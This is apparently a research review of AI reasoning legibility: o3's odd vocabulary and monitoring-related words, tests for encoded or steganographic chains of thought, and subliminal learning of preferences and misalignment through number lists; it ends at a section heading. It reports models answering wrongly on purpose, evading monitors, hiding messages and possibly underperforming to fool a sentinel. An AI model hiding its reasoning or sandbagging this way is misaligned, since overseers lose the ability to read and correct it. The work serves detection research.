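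A second user repeated the "glitch" prompt and got a much less clear result: o3 mentioned only wanting a "glitchy feel". "Glitch" is also a more natural theme for a puzzle than "disclaim", so o3 had more reason to respond to it. When this user tried near-synonyms of the odd words, including "renounce sauce renounce visions", o3 only briefly mentioned "renouncing references". OpenAI shows users only a summary of o3's reasoning, so o3 could have commented on the odd words in reasoning that the summary left out.

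With one prompt of each kind, there are two ways to assign the labels, so a permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.5. With five of each, there are 252 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.004. A fair test would use many requests and many sets of replacement words, matched for how common they are and how well they suit the request.

### Loops, "Myself" and "Redwood"

The strangest passages are loops, in which o3 repeats a few of the words ten times or more. In one transcript quoted by 1a3orn, o3 was considering whether people could tell that it had answered wrongly on purpose. It kept repeating "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim", wrote "Ok I'm going insane", and then returned to the question. This fits the idea that nonsense helps o3 start afresh, but it also fits o3 getting stuck and eventually escaping. To test which is right, researchers could stop o3 just before a loop begins,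 have it continue many times with and without the loop, and see which continuations do better.

Outside the loops, some of the words seem to mean something. In the sentence "This overshadows user instruction because developer-level instructions outrank user instructions", a reader can replace "overshadows" with "overrides" without changing the meaning. The meaningless uses of "overshadow" therefore don't show that every use is meaningless.

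"Redwood" is a clearer case. Redwood Research is a real AI safety organisation, and o3 uses its name for almost anything to do with safety research or testing. In March 2026, OpenAI published an analysis by Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of an early version of o3, which wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" across five alignment tests. The word therefore carries some information about what the model is considering, and a monitor could learn to look for it. Researchers could test whether the word also affects the model's behaviour by replacing it with the name of an unrelated organisation.

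It is less clear whether "Myself" has a special meaning. Schoen thinks o3 often uses it for the part of itself that writes the reasoning, as distinct from the ChatGPT that answers the user. nostalgebraist had the same idea at first but came to doubt it, because many uses seem interchangeable with "I". One transcript in the analysis supports both views, since it contains "Myself (analysis channel)" and, soon after, "Myself as ChatGPT". A fair test would show people sentences containing "Myself" or "I", with the pronoun blanked out, and ask which persona each refers to. If Schoen is right, people should choose the reasoning persona much more often for "Myself" than for "I".

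### Before the safety training

The March 2026 analysis looked at o3 during the reinforcement learning that improved its abilities, before OpenAI trained it to behave safely. Early on, o3 rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". As training continued, it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to whatever might be monitoring or scoring it from outside the scenario. This is some of the best evidence that training can shift the meaning of o3's words.

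OpenAI found these words through extensive manual review, so its researchers could have picked words whose use seemed to change, much as someone could pick spellings of a rabbi's name to suit the result. The researchers could guard against this by choosing the words from half of the transcripts, measuring the change in the other half, and comparing it with the change in equally common words. Readers can also easily guess the new meanings, so the words are far from a private language.

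The odd words appeared before safety training, but the repetitive loops were much rarer then. Schoen was surprised to conclude that the worst of the loops came from the safety training, which trained o3 on examples of reasoning. If that's right, o3 didn't learn to loop as a way to solve hard problems. The loops would still be a by-product of training, but from a different stage than most people had suspected. OpenAI has released only a few transcripts from before safety training, so outsiders can't check how much rarer the loops were.

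### Schoen and nostalgebraist

Schoen and nostalgebraist agree that the long loops probably do nothing, but they disagree about what o3 shows about reasoning models in general. Schoen argues that training a model only to get right answers will shift the meanings of its words unless the developer prevents it. As evidence, Schoen cites DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was hard to read, and a Meta report that gibberish can increase late in training when some gibberish attempts happen to succeed. Schoen compares the early o3 transcripts to hasty notes on a phone, which make sense to the writer and hardly anyone else, and does not claim that models invent alien languages.

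nostalgebraist sees o3 as an outlier. The reasoning of other companies' models, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen and Kimi, is much closer to ordinary English, and some of these models are more capable than o3. On this view, a model that already reasons readably when reinforcement learning starts may well stay readable, and o3's vocabulary is the result of a poorly controlled training process.

Schoen and nostalgebraist also disagree about the evidence from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had said that from Claude 4.5 onwards it no longer trained directly on the chain of thought, and the reasoning stayed readable, which seemed to favour nostalgebraist. It then emerged that Anthropic had accidentally shown some of the reasoning to the system that graded several recent models during training. Schoen took this as a sign that training had kept the reasoning readable. nostalgebraist answered that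 the grader had no instructions about what to do with the reasoning, and that training applied to o3's reasoning had made it harder to read, so nobody could assume whether such pressure would make reasoning more or less readable.

nostalgebraist also charged that Schoen's view could fit any observation. When R1 appeared to write gibberish, Schoen counted it as support. When R1 turned out to be readable, Schoen pointed out that DeepSeek had trained it to be. Schoen made a similar charge in return, that blaming each unreadable model on its own training fault can explain anything afterwards and predict nothing.

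Both charges have some merit. DeepSeek did retrain R1 to make it easier to read, so Schoen wasn't inventing an excuse. But if a readable R1 doesn't count against the theory, then R1 could only have counted in its favor. The same is true of models whose training is secret, and Schoen accepts that Gemini and Grok are not evidence either way. That leaves very few cases. GPT-5 also uses some of o3's odd words, but it may have learned them from o3, so it isn't clearly an independent case.

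A controlled experiment would be more useful than further arguments about finished models. Researchers could take an open-weight model, teach some copies to reason in clear English, leave the others unchanged, and then train all of them with rewards only for correct answers. They would choose a measure of readability beforehand and apply it throughout training. If Schoen is right, both groups will drift away from readable English, whereas if nostalgebraist is right, the copies taught to reason clearly will mostly stay readable.

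### Newer models

Later models have other oddities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, published in February 2026, reports Apollo Research's finding that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts such as Chinese, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. Schoen cites this as a change that nobody who saw o3's vocabulary as a one-off fault would have predicted.

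A 34-fold increase over GPT-5 is large, but these words look less like a code than "marinade" does. Apollo found that they often made sense in the sentence, so a bilingual reader could follow them. They were also more common when the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops, so some of them may have the same cause as the loops.

Early in 2026, nostalgebraist wrote that it would be surprising if Claude ever became as illegible as o3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, bears on that prediction. It describes the model's reasoning as denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and rare passages that are almost completely illegible. The worst examples came from a card puzzle used in its reinforcement learning. In most of the long attempts, the model began in understandable language and gradually moved to invented jargon,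 odd punctuation and emojis. It usually returned to normal writing shortly before it used a tool or answered a person.

This makes the gap between the companies look smaller than nostalgebraist expected, and it fits Schoen's view that reinforcement learning can pull reasoning away from plain English. But the final model rarely writes this way, whereas o3 routinely uses odd words. The card-puzzle text also has obvious links to its subject. "K♣→t2", for example, probably means moving the king of clubs to the second column. Researchers could test this by writing rules for turning the shorthand into moves and counting how many are legal in the puzzle the model was solving. For the null model, they would pair each passage with a different puzzle. If the true pairings gave far more legal moves than the shuffled ones, the shorthand would carry information about the game.

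In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's reasoning was less likely to include incriminating information, and the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning, which would be much harder to notice than "marinade". *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical commentary on the card, lists its claims about steganography as unjustified. OpenAI's statement is more reassuring if its methods were likely to detect such reasoning. OpenAI could measure this by planting reasoning with known hidden messages among ordinary transcripts and reporting how many its methods find.

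## Looking for reasoning hidden in a chain of thought

Readers can at least notice the odd words in o3's reasoning. But a chain of thought could also read as ordinary English while its exact wording carries a second computation that the model uses and human readers miss. Reading more carefully wouldn't reveal it, so researchers alter or replace the text and check whether the model still gets the right answer.

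### Four replacements

Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems when it writes out its reasoning first. If researchers delete the reasoning and the model still solves 90%, the text isn't contributing to these answers, through a code or otherwise. If accuracy falls to 20%, the text helps, but the test doesn't show how.

The text might help only by giving the model more time to compute, which is also one possible explanation for o3's odd words. Filler of equal length, such as a row of dots, provides the same computing time but has no meaning. If accuracy stays at 20% with filler, extra computing time alone doesn't explain the benefit.

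Paraphrasing a chain of thought changes its wording but keeps its meaning. If the model still solves 90% of the problems using the paraphrase, it didn't need anything encoded in the original choice of words. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the paraphrase may have lost a step of the argument.

The last replacement is the reasoning from another question. Models rarely see a long row of dots before an answer, so dots may lower accuracy just because they are unfamiliar. Reasoning about a different problem is fluent text of a familiar kind. If the model still answers well with it, the content of the reasoning can't matter much.

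| What replaces the reasoning | If the model uses what the words say | If it needs only computing time | If it uses a code in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Filler of equal length | Accuracy falls | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Another question's reasoning | Accuracy falls | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| A paraphrase | Little change | Little change | Accuracy falls |

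Only the paraphrase distinguishes a code from ordinary reasoning, so a test for encoded reasoning is only as good as its paraphrases.

Some researchers count changed answers instead of correct ones. *CASE* (2026) replaces every token of the reasoning with an ellipsis and reports the share of 500 questions on which the answer changes. That share needs a baseline, because a model whose words are sampled at random will sometimes change its answer even when its reasoning is left intact. If 8% of answers change when researchers rerun the model with its own reasoning, a change of 10% with ellipses is little evidence that the ellipses had an effect.

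*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain of thought with a single set of three dots, because earlier work found filler more reliable when it doesn't repeat. But three dots give the model almost no extra computing time, so the test can show that the model needed its reasoning, but not whether it needed the content or only the extra computing time.

### The first tests, in 2023

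Many later tests build on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues gave a language model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long.

Reasoning helped most on algebra word problems, where it raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On easy science questions, the model scored 96% with or without it. On a text-completion task, reasoning lowered accuracy from 71% to 66%. The last two tasks therefore showed no benefit that hidden reasoning could explain.

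The filler was a row of dots, up to the length of the longest chain of thought for the question. It did not improve accuracy on any task, and longer rows slightly lowered accuracy on two tasks.

For the paraphrase test, another language model reworded the beginning of each chain of thought, and the original model continued from there. The paraphrasing model did not see the question, which made it less likely to add a correct answer. Lanham and colleagues did not paraphrase the ending because it almost always contains the answer, which any good paraphrase would preserve. Accuracy with the paraphrased text closely matched accuracy with the original text on almost every task.

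Lanham and colleagues concluded that neither extra computing time nor particular phrasing was responsible for the benefit of reasoning. Their paraphrase test does not fully rule out hidden encoding, because the original model wrote the rest of each chain of thought itself and could have encoded something there. They also note that they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers, so there may be explanations their tests don't cover.

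The filler result may not hold for newer models. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning. Redwood Research has since found that some leading models solve more mathematics problems when given uninformative extra tokens. Anyone testing a current model for a code therefore has to measure how filler affects that model.

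Quanta Magazine reports that when Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. This is evidence that the words didn't matter in that task and that they didn't contain a code, since irrelevant text would have destroyed it. The researchers who spoke to Quanta accepted that negative findings, especially about smaller open models, may not apply to the latest commercial ones.

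### Training on paraphrased reasoning

Researchers could also paraphrase each part of the reasoning as a model writes it, before the model can use the original wording. But the interruptions may themselves reduce accuracy. When Fabien Roger of Anthropic explored this in 2025, asking Claude to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on a mathematics test by 7%, even without paraphrasing.

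Roger therefore used training to test for a code. He took 10,000 chains of thought that had led an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to correct answers in mathematics, and had an older Claude model paraphrase them. He then took the base model, which had not yet had reinforcement learning, and trained one copy on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the reasoning worked partly through a code that paraphrasing removed, the copy trained on the paraphrases should have done worse.

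The two copies scored almost the same. Roger also trained models to answer with no reasoning, or after counting from 1 to 3,000, and both kinds did poorly. The test could therefore detect the loss of useful reasoning, but Roger didn't plant a code to check whether the test could detect its removal.

Roger judged that the paraphrases had broken at least a fifth of any link between the wording and the reasoning. If so, a code could account for at most five times the accuracy gap between the two copies, or about 7 percentage points. Reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points. The bound is rough, because losing a fifth of a code might reduce its benefit by much less than a fifth.

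Anwar and Piskorz tested how much of a planted signal paraphrasing removes. They taught a language model to hide a fact about the applicant in each summary of a loan application, and to use that fact to decide whether to grant the loan. They planted six signals, two each in the formatting, the wording and the meaning. Before paraphrasing, the model made the correct decision every time. They paraphrased 1,000 new summaries for each signal, once with mild instructions adapted from Roger's and once with instructions to disrupt every possible signal.

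| Where the signal was | Correct decisions after mild paraphrasing | Correct decisions after aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 95–100% |

For four of the six signals, mild paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 4 points or less. Even if losing the signal completely would have lowered accuracy by only 30 points, a 4-point drop is about 13% of that loss, less than the fifth that Roger assumed. This doesn't refute Roger's bound, because the paraphrasing model and the task were different, but it shows that the assumption needs testing. Signals in the meaning survived because a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

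Aggressive paraphrasing removed more of the signals but also damaged the summaries. A language model compared 600 paraphrased summaries with the originals and judged that 16% had lost or changed important content. In one, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. Anwar and Piskorz then paraphrased summaries with no planted signal, and accuracy on the applications that deserved rejection fell from 67% to 59%. Without this control, someone could have mistaken a drop in accuracy caused by damaged summaries for the loss of a code.

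These results matter in practice because Anthropic used Roger's method to test Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anwar and Piskorz, no other leading company had publicly reported testing for encoded reasoning as of April 2026.

### Planted faults as positive controls

Researchers need models with known faults to check whether the tests can tell one kind of hidden reasoning from another. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, to have such faults. They used three kinds of puzzle that another small model solved at most 18% of the time without reasoning and more than 92% of the time with it.

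One copy learned to write its reasoning in a fixed code. Another learned to write about an unrelated problem before giving the correct answer, so any useful calculation had to happen inside the network. A third got the correct answer in its prompt and only had to justify it. A fourth learned to write ordinary reasoning, for comparison.

Instead of counting correct answers, Liu and colleagues measured how probable the model's original answer remained after a change to its reasoning. If p₁ is the probability with the original reasoning and p₂ the probability after the change, the score is

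score = (log p₁ − log p₂) / −(log p₁ + log p₂)

A score near 0 means the change made little difference, and a score near 1 means the model now assigns its original answer a very low probability. The sign is reversed for paraphrases, so a paraphrase that makes the original answer very improbable scores close to −1.

The scale can exaggerate small disturbances when the model is very confident. A fall in probability from 99% to 90% scores 0.83, while a fall from 50% to 25% scores only 0.33. It is therefore safer to report accuracy as well.

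As intended, removing the reasoning identified the copy that already had the answer, paraphrasing identified the code, and swapping identified the copy that wrote about something else. The paraphrase signal was strongest early in training and later faded on one of the puzzles, so a single check at the end could have missed it. Paraphrases written by a different model gave similar scores.

These were fairly easy cases. When the researchers removed its reasoning, the copy that justified a given answer still had that answer in its prompt, so it did well. The copy that wrote in code had the whole codebook in its prompt. A model that had developed a subtle code during reinforcement learning would have no codebook in its prompt, and its text might look ordinary. Liu and colleagues also point out that removing or swapping the reasoning may disturb some models only because they have never seen such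 text, and that passing all three tests doesn't prove a chain of thought is honest.

### Hidden digits and a stated chance baseline

Another approach is to ask models to hide their reasoning and test whether they can. Success means little if a model could easily answer correctly without hidden reasoning. When Zolkowski and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.5 to hide its reasoning, its accuracy was almost the same as with no reasoning. One of their problems had only two possible answers, so a random guess would be right half the time.

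Karpov's NEST tests (2026) included a toy counting task that was much harder to pass by luck. A model had to convey four digits through an innocent-looking text, and the chance of matching any one digit by accident was about 6%. If the digits are independent, the chance of matching all four is about 0.06⁴, on the order of 1 in 100,000. Karpov observed exact matches 54% of the time.

Chance can't explain this even if the independence assumption is wrong. If a text with the first digit right always had the other three right, the chance of a full match would be 6%, still far below 54%. Anyone can check this because Karpov stated the baseline.

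The result shows that a model could convey a short sequence when asked to, but not that it could reason in secret, because counting requires very little reasoning. Karpov's tests also included mathematics problems that the model would have had to work out in the hidden text, and it did not succeed at these.

Two of the answers to the mathematics problems were correct, but they did not count as hidden reasoning, because a model can guess an answer or calculate it inside the network without any hidden text. To count as a success, the hidden text would have to contain working that leads to the answer, and the model would have to do better with that text than with filler or no reasoning.

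### No sample of innocent reasoning

All of these tests change the text and observe the effect. The classical way to detect steganography is to compare the unaltered text with samples known to contain no hidden message. To check a photograph, for example, an investigator can take thousands of pictures with the same kind of camera and look for statistical differences. This method cannot detect a message that leaves the statistics exactly as they were, a limit that the cryptographer Christian Cachin formalized.

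Anwar and Piskorz explain that collecting innocent samples is circular for reasoning models, because an investigator would already have to know which chains of thought contain no encoded reasoning, and that is what the test is meant to determine. With a camera, the investigator controls how the innocent pictures are made, but a suspect model is the only source of its own normal reasoning.

Comparing against another model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because models differ widely in how they write, as o3's vocabulary shows. An earlier version of the same model is a closer match, but training changes a model's style for many reasons unrelated to hidden reasoning.

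Language-model graders also need some idea of what is normal, and they can miss a code that looks ordinary.

### Measuring who benefits from a text

Anwar and Piskorz measure how much more a text helps a reader who can decode it. They compare a receiver, which may know the code, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know it. If a model is suspected of sending messages to itself through its chain of thought, that model is the receiver.

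Both readers answer the same questions, once with the suspicious text and once without it, and neither may write any reasoning of its own. The text's usable information for a reader is the improvement in that reader's score:

usable information = score with the text − score without it

The steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus the sentinel's. Dividing it by the receiver's usable information gives a normalised gap with a maximum of 1:

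normalised gap = 1 − (sentinel's usable information / receiver's usable information)

In one experiment, models had to work out whether a coin showed heads or tails after a series of flips, and they had learned to use codewords in their reasoning. The reasoning text improved the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points, and that of a sentinel that knew half of the codewords by 37 points. The gap is therefore 15 points. The normalised gap is 15/52, or 0.29, which means that about 29% of the text's usefulness was available to the receiver but not to the sentinel.

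The normalised gap rose to 0.92 when the sentinel knew none of the codewords. It was about 0 when both readers were the same model, which is the baseline because identical readers can decode the same things. Giving a sentinel more time to think about the text also reduced the gap, and the sentinel worked out what the codewords meant more often.

The method needs no sample of innocent text, and it can in principle detect a message that leaves no statistical trace. But it measures only a difference in benefit, which can have other causes. For example, a less capable sentinel may get less out of an honest argument. Anwar and Piskorz recommend trying several sentinels, because a gap that persists with very capable ones is harder to explain this way. The method can also err in the other direction. In one test, a weaker sentinel gained more than the receiver from readable text because it had done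 worse on its own, which made the gap negative.

The choice of question is a more serious difficulty. When Anwar and Piskorz scrambled the words of some mathematical reasoning but left the numbers readable, the gap was close to zero for a sentinel predicting the answer but rose sharply for one judging whether the text mentioned being under evaluation. An investigator who asked only the first question would have found nothing. The investigator also needs to know the right answers. A hidden instruction that takes effect only after the test will leave no gap.

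A model could also deliberately perform badly when given the text, which would make the text look less useful to the receiver. Anwar and Piskorz suggest keeping the sentinel's identity secret, so that the model can't calculate how badly it needs to perform. Even without deception, poorly written prompts can make either reader perform below its ability. This causes a false alarm if it affects the sentinel, and may let a real code go unnoticed if it affects the receiver.

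The normalised gap is also unreliable when the receiver gains little from the text, because the difference between the two gains is divided by the receiver's gain. In a test on loan applications, the receiver gained only 0.11 and the sentinel gained about twice as much, which gave a normalised gap of −1. It is therefore better to report both gains alongside the ratio. The evidence for the method so far comes mainly from codes that the researchers planted, so nobody knows how large a gap ordinary differences between models would produce.

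### What should count as steganography

The loan test was based on a disputed example from Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who had trained a model to summarise loan applications and then make a decision from the summary. The "correct" decisions in the data depended on the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised the model for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of one nationality more negatively, which the researchers called steganographic.

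Karpov objects that nothing in these summaries is hidden. Anyone can read the negative tone, so he calls it dog-whistling and reserves "steganography" for text that looks innocent and needs a special decoding rule. He makes a similar objection to experiments in which models replaced forbidden words with unusual symbols, because the symbols are openly strange and a monitor could ask the model what they mean. He also excludes cases in which a model makes up a readable excuse for breaking the rules. Among the remaining cases, he sees only toy demonstrations of steganographic reasoning and no convincing dangerous example.

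The decision-theoretic measure partly supports Karpov. When Anwar and Piskorz trained their own model on the loan task, it and an untrained copy both made the right decision about 88% of the time after reading the summaries. The trained model had no advantage, so by this measure the summaries contained no steganography. But Anwar and Piskorz note that the original model first relied on tone, which any capable reader could use, and after much more training switched to a private code that gave it an advantage. Karpov's objection therefore fits the first stage much better than the second.

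The distinction affects which defence will work. Asking about strange symbols may reveal their meaning, but paraphrasing a biased summary will usually preserve the bias. Reading one summary won't reveal the bias, because a negative description of a single applicant may be fair. To detect it, investigators could have people rate the tone of many summaries without knowing the applicants' nationalities, then run a permutation test on the nationality labels. Shuffling the labels only among applicants with similar finances would keep a real difference in income or expenses from being mistaken for prejudice.

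## Subliminal learning: a hidden signal that survived its controls

Unlike the negative tone in those loan summaries, which anyone could read, the hidden signal that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 is not carried by tone or wording. They made a language model favour owls, had it write lists containing only numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model also came to favour owls. They called this subliminal learning. Other researchers have reproduced the effect, though it depends heavily on the model and how it is trained.

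### How a preference passes through numbers

The model that writes the lists is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. The teacher usually gets its preference from a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, which might begin "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The researchers ask the teacher to continue sequences such as "145, 267, 389" with more numbers, and a filter keeps only answers that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. The student starts as a copy of the same model without the prompt. The researchers fine-tune it, or continue its training, on the remaining lists and then ask it questions such as "What is your favourite animal?"

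Cloud and colleagues found the effect for both favourite animals and misaligned behaviour, and in numbers, code and chains of thought. *Nature* published the study in 2026. According to Nature Asia's notice, the researchers cautioned that the preferences they chose were simple and that the mechanism was unclear.

OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for the GPT-4.1 models used in the main experiments, so van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the work on models that anyone can download, in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. For each preference, the teacher wrote 30,000 lists. The researchers filtered and sampled these down to 10,000, then trained five students on them.

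The effect also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It was uneven for animals. Students trained on lists from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than a control student did. The effect was stronger for politicians. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for students trained on lists from a teacher that favoured him.

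Five students are weaker evidence than they seem, because all five learned from the same 10,000 lists. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the result varies much more between sets of lists than between students trained on the same set. They therefore generated six sets for most of their experiments, and still found strong effects for several animals.

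### What the controls exclude

Fine-tuning on numbers might change a model's favourite animal regardless of which model generated them. To check this, researchers train a control student on number lists from a teacher without the preference. The 0.06% figure for Trump comes from such a student, so neither the number task nor the extra training can explain the rise to 78%.

Any prompt about loving an animal might also make the teacher write unusual lists, which could make the student more enthusiastic about animals in general. Cloud and colleagues tested students on animals other than the one their teacher loved. With one or two exceptions, students in the Qwen experiment hardly ever named these other animals, so the lists passed on a preference for a particular animal.

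To check whether the filter had missed a visible clue, Cloud and colleagues had people and language models look for the trait in the data. They also put the data in a model's prompt instead of training on it. None of these tests reliably revealed the trait. If the numbers contained an ordinary message, a capable model should have been able to read it in the prompt.

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish lists written with a preference from lists written without one. Given one of each, it would pick the list written with a preference 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that the two kinds could not be meaningfully separated, which is fair for individual lists. But if they tested the classifier on 3,000 lists of each kind, 53% would be about four standard errors above chance. A student learns from 10,000 lists, so a difference too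 weak to identify one list could still add up across all of them.

### Recovering the teacher's prompt

The lists do contain enough information to identify the preference. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, reasoned that if a model wrote its lists under the prompt "You love cats", it should predict those lists best when given that prompt again. They proved that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, no other prompt predicts the lists better. On their real, filtered lists, the model's average prediction error was 0.523 with no prompt and 0.410 with the original prompt.

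To search for the prompt, they put adjustable numbers where the system prompt would go and tuned them until the model best predicted the lists. They then asked the model to write out its system prompt in words and kept the sentences that predicted the lists best. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One prompt recovered from the cat lists described an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

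The 20 runs used only four sets of lists, one each for cats, dogs, eagles and owls, so they are not 20 independent successes. If the method had produced those four names in random order, it would have matched all four 1 time in 24. But it could have named any animal or none, so the chance of matching all four by luck is much lower.

Hu and colleagues also gave examples of the lists to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and had it propose prompts over many rounds, telling it how well each one predicted the lists. In 20 runs it never named the animal, and its suggestions were more like instructions for a number puzzle. A method that used the teacher's own network could find the information, but another model reading the numbers could not.

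### Why the student has to match the teacher

Subliminal learning works most reliably when the teacher and student come from the same model, which is strong evidence against an ordinary meaning in the numbers. One comment published with the blog post *Was it owl a dream* suggests that "087" resembles the word "owl" in the style of spelling that replaces letters with digits. If that explained the effect, other language models should also learn to like owls from the lists, because they have read plenty of such spelling too. A signal that depends on the details of one network should have little effect on other models.

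The comparison needs a positive control, because some models don't acquire preferences even from their own lists. Van der Weijden and colleagues, for example, found almost no effect in Ministral-8B. If Ministral failed to learn from Qwen's lists, we couldn't conclude anything about what those lists contain.

Exceptions to the rule mostly involve text more varied than numbers. Hu and colleagues used a small model to score 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers, and selected the 25,000 pairs that best matched a prompt telling the model to be sycophantic. Training on these pairs also made unrelated models more sycophantic. But the selected answers are ordinary prose, so their meaning could have contributed in a way that filtered numbers could not.

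### A small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why shared starting weights matter. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a short version of the argument. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J record how much each weight affects the outputs that the student will copy. If the change is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. The student's first training step, which reduces that difference, is then

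step = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the step goes towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

Δ · step = η‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. If the teacher's change affects the copied outputs at all, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its output on number lists is 2a + b, and its liking for owls is a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises each weight by 0.1, which raises its number output by 0.3. The student copies only the number output. Since a affects that output twice as much as b, a small training step might raise a by 0.06 and b by 0.03. This raises the student's liking for owls by 0.09, although nobody trained it on owls. In a different model, liking for owls might be a − 3b,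 and the same step would lower it by 0.03.

The theorem covers only the first small training step, and real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens in later steps, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. They trained the teacher on digits using the ten outputs. The student started from the same random weights and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

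Across 100 runs, the students recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. About 78% of the training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the students matched the spare outputs just as well. This shows that the students learned to recognise digits because of that small part of each step.

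Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that this kind of transfer requires shared starting weights, and found that more of the teacher's ability transfers when there are more spare outputs. Zhang and Chen found that transfer weakens again if the teacher's weights move too far from their starting values, where the approximation behind the theorem no longer holds.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the usual owl experiment, where a system prompt changes the teacher's behaviour but not its weights, so Δ is zero. The effect with prompted teachers therefore needs a further explanation. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with teachers they had fine-tuned to have a preference, which fits the theorem better.

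### Linked tokens and divergence tokens

*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus et al., 2025) proposed that certain numbers are linked to certain animals inside a model. A model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens but represents them with only a few thousand values, so it can't adjust every token's probability separately. Making "owl" more likely may also make "087" slightly more likely. A teacher that favors owls would then write "087" more often, and a student that learned to do the same would become more likely to say "owl".

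They picked the linked numbers by asking a prompted model for its favourite animal and seeing which number tokens had the highest probability. For most animals, these numbers were more common in that animal's lists than in other animals' lists. Telling Qwen that it loved the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. A fair baseline for that result would be the same prompt with many randomly chosen numbers.

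*Was it owl a dream* suggests that the links may come partly from selecting the largest of many random changes. In data that Zur's team published, a preference for peacocks raised nearly all the numbers by a similar amount, while a preference for octopuses raised none. The post describes one night's work, and its author calls the result inconclusive. Selection also can't easily explain why the linked numbers were more common in the matching lists, because Zur and colleagues chose those numbers without using the lists.

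Simon Schrodi and colleagues offered another explanation in 2025. Teachers with different favourite animals would write the same next token at most places in a list. The team called the tokens at the few places where they would differ divergence tokens. For example, a cat-loving teacher might continue with 4 where an owl-loving one would continue with 7. Only tokens like these help to tell the teachers apart.

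The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers exclude some tokens from the student's training:

| Tokens excluded | If linked tokens carry the preference | If divergence tokens carry it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tokens | The effect disappears | The effect can remain | It remained |
| Divergence tokens | The effect can remain | The effect disappears | It disappeared |

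Zur and colleagues' own results also suggest that linked tokens explain only part of the effect. They expected linked tokens to be improbable, so they stopped the teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%. This reduced the owl effect in GPT-4.1 nano from 60% to about 28%, but did not eliminate it.

The exclusion tests support the divergence-token explanation, but mainly as an account of where the signal is. Divergence tokens are the places where the teacher's preference changes what it writes, so removing them should stop the transfer under almost any explanation. It still isn't obvious why learning to write 7 instead of 4 should change the student model's favourite animal.

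Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that also covers prompted teachers. They measured the average change that a prompt such as "You love cats" makes to a model's internal activity. Adding this change to an unprompted model's activity, called steering, can produce much the same preference. The change also slightly affects which numbers the model writes. A student can imitate those numbers by learning a similar internal change, which also affects its answers about animals.

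They tested this by removing the change from a prompted teacher while it wrote its lists. Students trained on those lists acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the change to a teacher without a prompt, students acquired the preference. Undoing the matching change in a trained student removed more than half of its preference, so this mechanism probably explains most of the effect but not all of it. The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Steering could not make Qwen favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn to favour them either.

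This also helps explain why the lists rarely work on other models. Steering a model towards an animal generally helped it predict lists from a teacher that was based on the same model and had a preference for that animal. But steering the model OLMo this way made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

### Where the effect fails

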